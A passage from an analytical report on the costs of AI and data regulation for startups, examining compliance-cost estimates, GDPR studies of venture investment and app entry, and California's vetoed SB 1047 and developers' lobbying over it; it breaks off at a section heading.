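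The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association all said in their filings that the estimate was far too low. Peko Wan, the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, told a trade publication that compliance could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Wan's company does not train frontier models, so this is an outsider's guess. Other critics objected to the rule's design. For example, Omaar (2024) opposed its compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*.

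Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate the hours needed to comply with three rules. These were the Commerce rule and two California privacy rules, one on risk assessments and the other on automated decisions.

| Hours in the first year | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce reporting rule | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |
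| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (with Grok) | 400–580 (with Claude) |
| California automated decisions | up to 360 | 80–300 | 450–730 (with Grok) | 450–730 (with Claude) |

Rinehart concludes that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than the government did. That is true of the California rules in later years but not of the Commerce rule, for which ChatGPT's estimate is below the official figure, Grok's is 14% above it, and Claude's is more than three times as high.

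This is weak evidence in any case. A language model playing a compliance officer has no timesheets to draw on, so it produces a plausible number from what people have written about compliance, including many complaints from industry. Rinehart had no record of actual hours to check the answers against. The research that inspired him based its simulated people on interviews with 1,052 real individuals and compared the simulations with those individuals, whereas he invented his compliance officers. He calls the estimates "heroic" and treats them as a gut check, which seems fair.

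The official number may not be much more accurate. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 200 paperwork estimates by federal agencies. One estimate was as much as $270 million too low, and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

The dispute hardly matters for a frontier developer, because even Wan's highest figure is less than 1% of the cost of a training run at 10^26 FLOP. If lawyers worked all 1,140 hours in Claude's estimate at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed, the work would cost about $115,000.

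### Where the 17% and the €400,000 come from

Two much better-known estimates are that the AI Act adds 17% to the cost of AI and that compliance costs a small firm €400,000. Both come from the study by Renda and colleagues, and neither is about frontier models.

Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of five requirements that the Commission had proposed for high-risk applications, such as software that decides university admissions. They listed the tasks involved, gave each a number of minutes from standard tables, and multiplied the total of 343 hours by an average wage of €32 an hour to get €10,977. Extra staff, security tests and data brought the estimate to €29,277 a year.

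They compared this figure, €29,277, with an "AI unit" worth €170,000, roughly what a custom AI system cost according to several commercial websites. That makes it 17.22% of the unit's value. Human oversight and robustness tests account for almost two-thirds of the €29,277.

The percentage depends on several assumptions:

- The firm does none of the required work already. Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and experience to reduce the cost by about 36% by 2025, which would bring 17% down to 11%.
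- Labour costs €32 an hour. Experts at the study's workshops said this was too low for AI specialists, so the true figure could also be higher.
- Costs rise in step with the price of the system. A system worth €340,000 counts as two units and costs twice as much to bring into compliance.

Under the last assumption, the method gives every firm the same percentage, so the 17% can't be used to show that rules hurt small firms more. The method also gives implausibly high costs for frontier models. Seventeen percent of Grok 4's $490 million training run would be about $83 million, more than 50 times The Future Society's total for a 10^26 model.

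The number spread through *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), which estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, which Tech Monitor describes as part of a pro-industry think tank.

CEPS, the research institute that led the Commission's study, replied two months later in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It thought Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment in Europe, although the study assumed that only 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk. CEPS was defending its own work, but the yearly totals that Renda and colleagues give for 2021 to 2025 do add up to only about €4.4 billion, including certification, which is a seventh of Mueller's figure.

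The €400,000 figure has a better basis, though a narrow one. It is the top of a range, €264,400 to €401,450, for a company with 100 employees that has no quality management system and brings one high-risk product to market. The range covers the first year, with €193,000 to €330,050 for setting up the system and getting the product through assessment, plus €71,400 for audits and upkeep. Most of the numbers come from one expert on health software at Philips, who based them on Europe's medical device rules. Renda and colleagues showed them to a workshop, where six of the 11 people who responded thought they were the most realistic estimates.

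The press release for Mueller's report presented this as costs of "up to €400,000" for a typical small or medium-sized firm that "deploys" a high-risk system. CEPS pointed out that only providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, so a firm that only uses a high-risk system would not pay for one. A company that already has a quality management system pays much less, and Mueller and Commission staff also disagreed about how many companies have one. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*, the staff say that most companies making AI systems already do, so counting its cost would be misleading.

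Two later papers cite both numbers without much of their context. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, write that compliance could cost €400,000 for "some AI systems and models" and add 17% to development costs. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, repeat both figures when arguing for automated compliance. Neither paper explains that the 17% figure is based on a €170,000 product and a firm starting from nothing.

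The figures do fit one kind of startup fairly well, a young application firm with a high-risk product. Such a firm usually has no quality management system, and €400,000 is about a seventh of a $3 million seed round. Renda and colleagues assumed that half of most setup and audit costs are the same for every firm. On that basis, a company with 50 employees pays €216,000 to €319,000, only about a fifth less than the larger company, which has twice the staff. The researchers warned that the upfront cost "could effectively impose an entry barrier to the market", and some of the companies they interviewed said they might avoid regulated products altogether. Their estimates also leave out lawyers' fees and the cost of delay.

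Later estimates for high-risk products are no lower. Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine gives €320,000 to €600,000 for a company with 50 workers.

### What PerceptIn spent

PerceptIn, a startup that makes small self-driving vehicles, is one of the few AI companies to have published its own compliance costs. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) reports that the company budgeted $10,000 for compliance in a pilot in a European city and ended up spending $200,000, a 20-fold overrun. City officials asked for plans covering 40 different scenarios, and work that PerceptIn had expected to take 20 person-days took 400. Across the company's projects, compliance cost an average of $344,000 each.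 Comparing that average with the $10,000 budget would give a misleading 34-fold overrun, because the budget was for the pilot alone.

The $344,000 is an average across the company's projects, which each had about $150,000 in research and development costs. Wu and Liu also report that PerceptIn paid $25,000 a month for a test site in China, or $300,000 a year. In Japan, it spent $500,000 over two years, largely on a marketing campaign to win the government's confidence. Some of that spending presumably helped sell the vehicles too.

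Wu and Liu were PerceptIn's chief operating officer and chief executive, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the accounts. They contrast PerceptIn's compliance costs, at 2.3 times research and development, with the European estimate of 17%. The comparison doesn't work well, because a vehicle on a public road needs permission from national and local authorities and most software doesn't. It is even less useful for estimating a frontier developer's costs.

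They also simulate what happens when fixed compliance costs triple from $200,000 to $600,000. A startup with $2 million in revenue goes from a 13% profit margin to a 7% loss, while a "tech giant's" margin drops only from 22% to 20%. The inputs are invented, and the giant has revenue of just $20 million, so the same increase would have a negligible effect on a real one's margin.

PerceptIn's troubles are better evidence for published protocols than against regulation. China had no testing standard, so the company had to write its own test plan and convince officials it was good enough. In the European city, each answer from its engineers prompted another round of questions. An earlier paper about autonomous driving, *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (2021), describes a process with no explicit instructions, in which a vehicle launched commercially at least eight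 months after it was technically ready. Wu and Liu ask for a common global standard and an expert agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, so that startups at least know what to budget for.

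## Europe's data protection law: measured effects on young firms

To learn whether a rule keeps firms out of a market, researchers have to compare the number of firms, or the money invested in them, before and after the rule takes effect. An estimate of compliance costs can't show this. Economists have probably made this comparison more thoroughly for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, than for any other recent technology rule.

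The EU passed GDPR in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. Its effects are easier to study because the rules changed on one date for more than 20 million firms, and researchers can compare Europe with another large economy, the United States. Most studies use the difference-in-differences method. For example, if European venture deals fall by 10% after the law while American deals rise by 5%, researchers attribute the whole 15-point gap to the law. This assumes that the two would otherwise have moved in parallel, and that the law had no effect on the American group. Johnson (2023) warns in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a review of the field, that the second assumption often fails because GDPR covers foreign firms with European customers, and many international companies applied their new practices worldwide.

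### What the law asks of a small firm

GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including an email or IP address, so nearly every firm with customers or employees has to comply. A firm needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, to use this data. It has to tell people what it does with their data and let them see, correct, delete or move it. It must assess the risks of its data processing, keep the data secure and report breaches within 72 hours. Many firms also need a data protection officer, who can be an employee or an outside consultant.

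The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater. A startup with €1 million in revenue could therefore be fined 20 times its revenue, while a very large company could be fined at most 4%. In practice, regulators have treated small firms much more leniently. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, collected 1,730 published fines and found that a quarter were under €2,000. In 2018, however, investors had no record of actual fines to compare with the legal maximum.

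Survey estimates of what firms spent on compliance vary widely. Johnson cites a survey in which 74% of small and medium-sized organisations had spent more than $100,000. Demirer and colleagues cite averages ranging from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest. Some of the surveys come from companies that sell compliance services, and none shows whether the spending kept any firm out of the market.

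A data protection law can hold back a young firm in three ways. First, the firm takes on fixed compliance costs, such as a data protection officer's salary, that hardly depend on how much data it has. Second, it may no longer be able to collect the data its product needs, or may have to pay more to keep it. Third, customers may move to large suppliers even if the small one complies perfectly.

### Investors pulled back, mainly the American ones

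In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals for EU ventures with those for US ventures, and separately with those for ventures in the rest of the world, from January 2014 to April 2019. The journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports in *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) that monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the US after enforcement began. The fall was 30.3% for ventures up to three years old, 34% for early-stage deals and about 31% for ventures that relied more on data. Johnson adds that the effect was larger in countries whose data protection regulators had a reputation for strictness, which makes a coincidence less likely.

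A 26% fall in deals doesn't mean 26% fewer startups, because a firm can start without venture capital, and one that failed to raise money in late 2018 may have raised it later. Capital also moves freely across the Atlantic. If investors responded to GDPR by moving money from European ventures to American ones, the comparison counts that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a follow-up by Jia, Jin and colleagues, separated 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 by who invested. EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to US deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%, according to *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary from NBER, the American research organisation that issued the paper. Deals by European investors showed no statistically significant fall.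 Ventures raising money for the first time lost more than those that had raised it before.

This suggests that compliance costs were not the main problem. A startup pays the same for lawyers and a data protection officer whether its investors are European or American, so high costs should have put off both. American investors probably know less about how European regulators will apply the law, and find it harder to check whether the startup complies. Their estimate of p in the entry condition, the chance that the firm will be allowed to sell its product, therefore falls further than European investors' estimate.

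American investors who kept backing European ventures changed their approach. The average distance between the lead investor's headquarters and the venture shrank by 14%. The share of European deals that included both American and European investors rose by 37 percentage points, mostly because Americans joined as junior partners, which gave them access to local regulatory expertise.

A revised version of the paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), adds a comparison between industries that depend heavily on data and those that don't, to remove the effect of anything that hit all European ventures equally, such as a weak economy. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones still fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy industries. The result seems fairly solid, though Jia and Wagman received support for the earlier version from the Data Catalyst Institute, a technology think tank.

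The timing is also consistent with investor uncertainty. Deals fell much less after the EU passed the law in 2016 than after enforcement began, so two years' notice did not settle investors' doubts. Deals fell most in the first six months of enforcement, and NBER reports that the American pullback eased over time. Jia suggested in the publisher's summary that some investors held back because nobody could be sure what regulators would accept as compliance.

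### A third of the apps disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter before the law, compared with 600,000 in the second quarter of 2018. Over the year around the start of enforcement, 1.4 million apps disappeared, about 1.1 million more than usual, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%.

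Consumers lost little when the old apps went, since those apps had only about 3.3% of total usage. The missing new apps probably matter more, because GDPR also discouraged some that would have succeeded. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40%. Developers evidently can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the number of attempts also removes many of the successes.

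These findings depend on GDPR having caused the exits, and the evidence for that is weak. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. For developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan, the figure was between 37.7% and 50%. A difference-in-differences estimate from these numbers would be close to zero. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, but the numbers would look the same if something else had caused the exits.

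Google's own enforcement could also explain the spike in app exits. Google removed more than 700,000 apps in 2017 for breaking its policies, and it had threatened to hide or remove apps that asked for sensitive permissions without a valid privacy policy. Janßen and colleagues point out that Google's deadline passed in March 2017, more than a year before the spike, and that the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store. The Apple figures make a Google-specific cause less likely, but they don't rule out a general slowdown in the app business. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely as others to leave within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%), but either a privacy law or a platform's own privacy campaign would have that effect.

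Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) criticised the paper for lacking a control condition and a key variable, and concluded that it probably overestimates how many apps left the market. That seems right, at least for the claim that GDPR drove out a third of all apps.

The same paper has better evidence that the law deterred some developers. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had built an app but decided not to launch it. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it misses anyone who gave up entirely.

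Johnson's review also describes a more convincing comparison, by Koutroumpis and colleagues, between sectors that attract more attention from the British privacy regulator and sectors that attract less. In the more scrutinised sectors, market entry fell by 12% and exit rose by 13% relative to the others. This method leaves out any effect common to all sectors, so the total effect could be larger. Still, 12% is probably a better starting estimate of how much GDPR reduced entry than 47%.

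### Data became more expensive, especially for small firms

Demirer and colleagues measured the loss of data as an input more directly than anyone else. They used records from one of the largest cloud providers of how much data each customer stored and how much computing it bought. Johnson identifies the provider as Microsoft. They compared about 16,000 EU firms with about 16,000 American firms in the same industries, leaving out multinationals because the law covers only part of their data.

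In the first year of enforcement, the EU firms stored about 13% less data than expected based on the comparison with American firms. By the second year the gap was 26%, and they also used 15% less computing. The storage gap may partly or entirely reflect slower growth in the data they stored rather than deletion. Start-ups showed similar results.

To express this as a cost, Demirer and colleagues first estimated how firms combine data with computing, then calculated how much more expensive data must have become to explain the change in the mix. The increase averaged 22.4%, and was about twice as large for the smallest fifth of firms (28.6%) as for the largest (14%).

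The higher price of data adds little to a firm's total costs. Data accounts for only about 23% of firms' combined spending on data and computing, which is itself a small part of their total costs. Total production costs rose by 0.08% in manufacturing, 0.16% in services and 0.62% in software. If the burden grows in proportion to the increase in the price of data, the smallest software firms' production costs would rise by roughly 0.8%, which would lead very few founders to abandon a company.

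These figures cover only variable costs, which rise with the amount of data. They leave out most of what a new firm pays to get started, such as legal advice and the data protection officer. They also exclude new firms, because the sample contains only companies that had been steady cloud customers for a full year, well before enforcement began. Some firms lose revenue rather than pay more. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen.

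If GDPR deterred as much entry as Koutroumpis and colleagues found, higher running costs can't be the main reason. Fixed costs, lost revenue and uncertainty are more likely explanations.

### Customers kept their largest suppliers

Websites typically use outside technology vendors to sell advertising, measure traffic and host some of their content. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after enforcement began. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

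Each vendor that receives personal data adds legal risk for a website, so the website keeps the few it values most, and a small vendor could lose business without doing anything wrong. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020), a set of slides on the study, distinguishes this effect from economies of scale. A large vendor may have more resources for compliance, but business customers may also prefer it because its product is better. The largest vendors gain in both cases when customers use fewer vendors. According to an earlier draft by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, most of the increase in concentration came from vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

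Johnson and his co-authors found no sign that consent requests caused the concentration. Some economists had predicted that consent rules would favour large companies because people are more willing to click "yes" for a company they know. But websites rarely showed the list of vendors prominently, so few visitors would have known which companies they were agreeing to.

By the end of 2018, the fall in vendor use and the rise in concentration had disappeared from the market as a whole. Regulators issued no fines to this industry until the end of 2020, and many websites may have brought vendors back because they saw others do so without penalty. The effect lasted in advertising, the category regulators scrutinised most. A rule with active enforcement might therefore shift customers to large suppliers for longer than this law did in the market as a whole.

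How the law sets fines may also have affected who left. When Johnson and his co-authors looked at websites as a French visitor would see them, foreign sites with few European users had dropped more vendors than sites with mainly European users had. The foreign sites had little European revenue to protect, but a fine could reach 4% of their worldwide revenue. A startup testing the European market from abroad is in the same position.

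### Where the studies disagree

Most research finds that GDPR harmed firms, small ones more than large ones, but the size of the harm varies a lot. Koski and Valmari, whom Johnson cites, examined nearly 267,000 European and American firms and found no statistically significant effect on profit margins overall, but margins fell by 1.9% in data-intensive sectors. Estimates of lost website traffic range from about 0.5% to 15%, and one study found that traffic was roughly stable. Researchers also found no effect on how much news websites published or on the physical connections between internet networks.

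The law itself causes part of the disagreement, because visitors who refuse consent disappear from the traffic data and a researcher can mistake their absence for a drop in visits. Studies of 2018 also measure the effect of a rule that many firms were still breaking. In a survey from that year, most firms said they did not yet comply when enforcement began.

The evidence on innovation is also mixed. In a German survey from 2018, 35% of firms said that data protection rules hampered their innovation, while 4.7% said the rules helped it. Another study found that patents by IT service firms rose by 30%, although the estimate is imprecise. In interviews, startups and lawyers described products that founders had abandoned because of GDPR, as well as new companies that sold compliance software. By 2023 there were 368 privacy technology vendors, almost eight times as many as in 2017.

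### Whether official guidance helped

Governments have published material to help firms comply with the law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issues guidelines on how to interpret it. The British regulator explains how to weigh a firm's interest in using data against a person's privacy. The European Commission has adopted standard contract clauses that a firm can copy when it sends data abroad.

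It is unclear whether guidance, templates and toolkits made compliance cheaper for small firms. Johnson's review covers dozens of papers but discusses none that measures their effect. One reason may be that all parts of GDPR took effect at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. Guidance might be easier to study than the law, because national regulators have different resources and could have published their materials at different times. A researcher could compare small firms in countries that got a good toolkit early with similar firms elsewhere.

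The indirect evidence on whether published guidance helps isn't encouraging. In the German survey, 17 months after enforcement began, 36% of developers still named a lack of knowledge about the law's details as a challenge. Guidance could have helped with that, so whatever the regulators had published was evidently not enough for these developers. More developers complained of administrative burdens (85%) and additional costs (48%). A template can reduce paperwork, but firms still have to handle customers' requests to delete data.

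GDPR's design limits how much guidance can help. The law requires firms to take "appropriate" measures given the risks and the cost, and Johnson compares compliance to a cookbook rather than a checklist. A small firm can therefore follow published advice and still not know whether a regulator would accept the result.

Evidence on data transfers gives a rough idea of how much a more definite protocol might help. The European Commission can declare that a foreign country protects data adequately, which lets firms send personal data there without special arrangements. Johnson cites a study by Ferracane and colleagues, who found that these decisions were associated with a 6% to 14% increase in digital trade. Most of the effect came from decisions about the United States in 2000 and 2016. The figures measure trade between countries, not outcomes for small firms, and an adequacy decision removes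 a duty rather than explaining how to meet it. Still, they suggest that firms respond when a government gives them a clear answer.

However, the EU's highest court struck down the 2016 arrangement in 2020, and in May 2023 Meta received a €1.2 billion fine for processing European users' data in the US. A protocol's usefulness to a startup depends on its legal force, and a startup has less money than Meta to rebuild its systems if a court strikes the protocol down.

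### How much carries over to frontier AI

Almost any rule imposes fixed compliance costs, but they matter much less to frontier AI developers than to seed-stage startups. Most small and medium-sized organisations spent more than $100,000 on GDPR compliance. That amount is about 3% of a $3 million seed round, but less than 0.2% of a $60 million training budget.

GDPR reduced the data available to firms, but frontier safety laws typically let developers use as much data and computing power as they can afford. A cap on training compute would be an exception because it would restrict an input directly. GDPR still applies to developers who train on personal data. In a survey of AI startups that Johnson cites, firms said GDPR had made them create new positions, reallocate resources and delete data. These burdens come from privacy law, so they shouldn't be counted as effects of safety law.

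Customers could well move to large suppliers under a frontier AI rule, as websites did under GDPR when they kept Google. This weakens the case that safety rules will help unknown firms win trust. But Johnson notes that compliance with GDPR is hard to observe, so small vendors had trouble proving they were safe to use. A trusted independent test might spare small AI developers that problem.

The biggest difference between GDPR and frontier AI laws is the number of firms they cover. GDPR covers restaurants and one-person app studios, while frontier laws cover perhaps a few dozen developers. A regulator can talk to each of those developers, and investors who put a billion dollars into a new AI lab can pay lawyers to explain the law first. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 26% fall in venture deals to frontier startups. The figure is more relevant to application firms under a broad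 rule on how companies use AI, since they resemble the young, data-dependent ventures that lost the most funding. Even for them, it may be less accurate in the fifth year than in the first. American investors pulled back less as time passed, although the gap in data storage kept growing through the second year.

Under GDPR, a firm can usually launch its product without asking a regulator for permission, whereas some proposals for frontier AI would require approval first. None of these studies therefore measures the effect of waiting for approval, which was by far the largest added cost in the entry example.

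## California's vetoed bill and the charge that large developers want regulation

Unlike GDPR, California's Senate Bill 1047 would at first have covered almost nobody. When Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, defended it in July 2024, no publicly released model was large enough for the bill to cover. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so its effect on entry can't be measured, but readers can still check what investors and politicians said about startups against its text. The large developers have also had two more years to show what kind of regulation they want.

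### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. At Grok 4's rate of about a dollar per 10^18 operations, the two thresholds are roughly equal. But as computing gets cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations would no longer be covered once it cost less than $100 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the dollar threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. A newcomer training just above a fixed compute threshold would therefore have been better protected than under the European law.

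The bill had a separate test for fine-tuning, which means adjusting a trained model's weights with additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. At Grok 4's rate, 3×10^25 operations cost $30 million. The original developer also had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model, such as copies combined with other software, were safe.

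Before training began, the developer had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services
- be able to shut down the training run and every copy under its control
- write a safety and security protocol, with a testing procedure detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it.

The bill required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required the developer to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, to have an independent audit every year.

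The bill would have let a developer judge whether a model's risk was reasonable without anyone's approval, but the developer would have answered to the state's attorney general if it judged badly. In the entry condition, the bill would have added fixed costs and some legal risk, but no approval delay.

The bill capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million run. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also ask a court for damages, which had no cap, or for an order to stop a violation. Because a company can't lose more than it owns, a rich incumbent could lose more to uncapped damages than a startup could.

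### The case that it would hurt startups

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, set out the fullest version of the startup objection in a letter to Wiener in August 2024. Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young companies, had already organised its own letter. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that more than 140 companies signed it, in fields that include healthcare and finance. Most such companies build applications, so the bill would have given them no duties.

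Andreessen Horowitz argued that large companies have "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance, while startups must pay for outside counsel. Wiener had already answered this complaint by exempting models that cost less than $100 million to train. The firm called that threshold "largely meaningless" because many startups, including several in its portfolio, had raised well over $100 million.

Raising $100 million is very different from spending $100 million on computing for one model. If a startup's $100 million training run took up the same share of its research compute spending as at Z.ai or MiniMax, the startup would spend $430 million to $830 million on research compute in total, and it could afford lawyers. Andreessen Horowitz argued that even well-funded startups have little money left for lawyers, but the article it cited was about OpenAI.

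The firm also warned that at least three existing models exceeded 3×10^25 operations. The models it had in mind were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. SB 1047 would have covered none of them, because that threshold applied to fine-tuned versions of covered models, and none of the three was one. The firm's prediction that many more models would exceed the bill's main compute threshold within a few years was more plausible, though the $100 million condition would have exempted some of them.

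Liability drew the angriest exchange. An early version of the bill required developers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, and Y Combinator wrote in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called this a scare tactic because perjury requires a deliberate lie. Andreessen Horowitz replied that officers would have to swear to guesses about vague risks, and that lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable danger. That complaint seems reasonable. The final text required only a signed statement.

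Wiener also overstated his case when he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. According to *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill at that stage let the attorney general sue to enforce any provision. The legislature later narrowed the financial penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threat.

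The bill changed in other ways that matter to startups:

| Objection in the August letter | Final text |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning counts however little it costs | Counts only above $10 million |
| Anyone who modifies a covered model falls under the law | Duties fall only on those who train or heavily fine-tune one |
| A new state division can redraw the thresholds freely | An agency can change the compute figures, but not the dollar ones |
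| Competitors can request confidential safety documents | Exempt from public records requests |

Opponents' objections did not always reflect changes to the bill. In its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) objected to rules against models that cause "any kind of foreseeable harm", but the final bill concerned only mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, and harms of similar gravity.

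### Open models

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, had a better objection. Once they publish the weights, they can't correct a mistake by withdrawing the model, as a company that runs its model on its own servers can. SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care before release to ensure that others couldn't make the model dangerous by modifying it, and nobody knew how to test for that very well.

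Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. This addressed the complaint that a "kill switch" made open release impossible, but developers still had to consider later modifications to their models. The AI Alliance, an industry group launched by Meta and IBM, argued that the bill would "limit startups' access to advanced models" and make them more dependent on proprietary ones. If Meta had stopped publishing its largest models, startups that built on them would have lost a free input and some bargaining power with OpenAI and Anthropic.

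How much startups would have lost depends on which open models crossed the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest that Meta had published, did not. DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax's models, which cost far less than $100 million to train, would also have stayed outside the law. So the bill threatened future open models at the top of the range. Most startups could have kept using the models they had, but a startup that needed the best open model available would have been worse off.

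### Which objections concerned which firms

The few startups that train frontier models could have afforded most of the paperwork, which would have cost around 1.5% of a $100 million training run by The Future Society's figures. Security was the more serious problem, because the bill required "reasonable" protection against sophisticated attackers before training started. Although the bill set no fixed level of protection, a 50-person laboratory would still have had to build much of it from scratch.

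Another problem for newcomers got little attention. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider whether its protocol was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models, who are the incumbents. A startup with an unusual but safe approach might have had to explain to a judge why its protocol differed from Google's.

An official protocol could have helped here. Andreessen Horowitz itself complained that there were no standard metrics for AI safety, which makes audits difficult for both the auditor and the company. The bill required developers to "consider" guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and other reputable bodies. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to members of Congress who opposed the bill, pointed out that developers did not have to follow this guidance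 and that NIST had published some in July 2024. But developers who did follow it would not have been presumed to comply with the bill, and the official guidance on GDPR has the same weakness.

Application firms had two real worries, fewer open models and the sudden loss of a supplier. Andreessen Horowitz noted that if a court ordered a developer to shut down a model, every business that relied on it would lose access. The federal export controls of June 2026 had that effect on Anthropic's customers, with no California law involved.

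The bill would also have helped application firms. It would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's own liability onto customers in exchange for access to its products, which a startup has little power to refuse. The bill also called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the senator's office, describes CalCompute as low-cost access for researchers and startups. The cluster depended on money that the legislature had not yet provided.

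### The veto

Newsom's reasons were nearly the opposite of the startup objection. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used, applying strict standards to basic functions and overlooking high-risk settings.

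Newsom's veto message does not mention startups. In it, he refers to innovation in general terms and asks for rules based on evidence about how AI systems are developing. He may have had other reasons he chose not to state, since investors and large companies had lobbied him hard. But a law that followed his written reasoning would probably be worse for small firms than the bill he vetoed, because it would cover small models and, like Europe's high-risk rules, regulate uses such as medical or hiring decisions, where application firms work.

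### Most large developers fought the bill

Most large developers disliked SB 1047, though one that wanted to raise its rivals' costs should have liked it. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* covers the objections of Google, Meta, IBM and several trade groups. OpenAI also opposed the bill and said that Congress should handle the matter, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the Senate in 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. SB 1047 required no licence. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill.

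Altman's testimony in favour of licensing is probably the best single piece of evidence for the capture charge, since licensing is the kind of rule most likely to deter entry. But he also said smaller companies should be exempt, and OpenAI later opposed a bill with milder duties. Perhaps OpenAI wanted licensing only in the abstract, or only a federal licence that it could help design.

Anthropic instead asked for amendments in July 2024 and got some of them. It then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though parts remained "concerning or ambiguous" (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his part in a post in December 2026. According to the Chinese news site ifeng's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), he drafted several alternative designs for the bill, wrote most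 of the letter proposing the amendments, and telephoned the governor. He thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company supported the bill or stayed neutral, and he recalled that all the big companies hated it.

This is a participant's flattering account, but it fits the public record of who opposed the bill. It also confirms what Anthropic's critics had suspected, that one of the regulated companies helped write the rules. The post drew almost 1.9 million views and much anger. One user accused Amodei of seeking control over who may develop AI, and others thought he wanted to suppress open models that compete with Anthropic's.

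Fear of a catastrophe or fear of competition could explain Anthropic's involvement, so the better test is what it asked for.

### What Anthropic asked for, and who would pay

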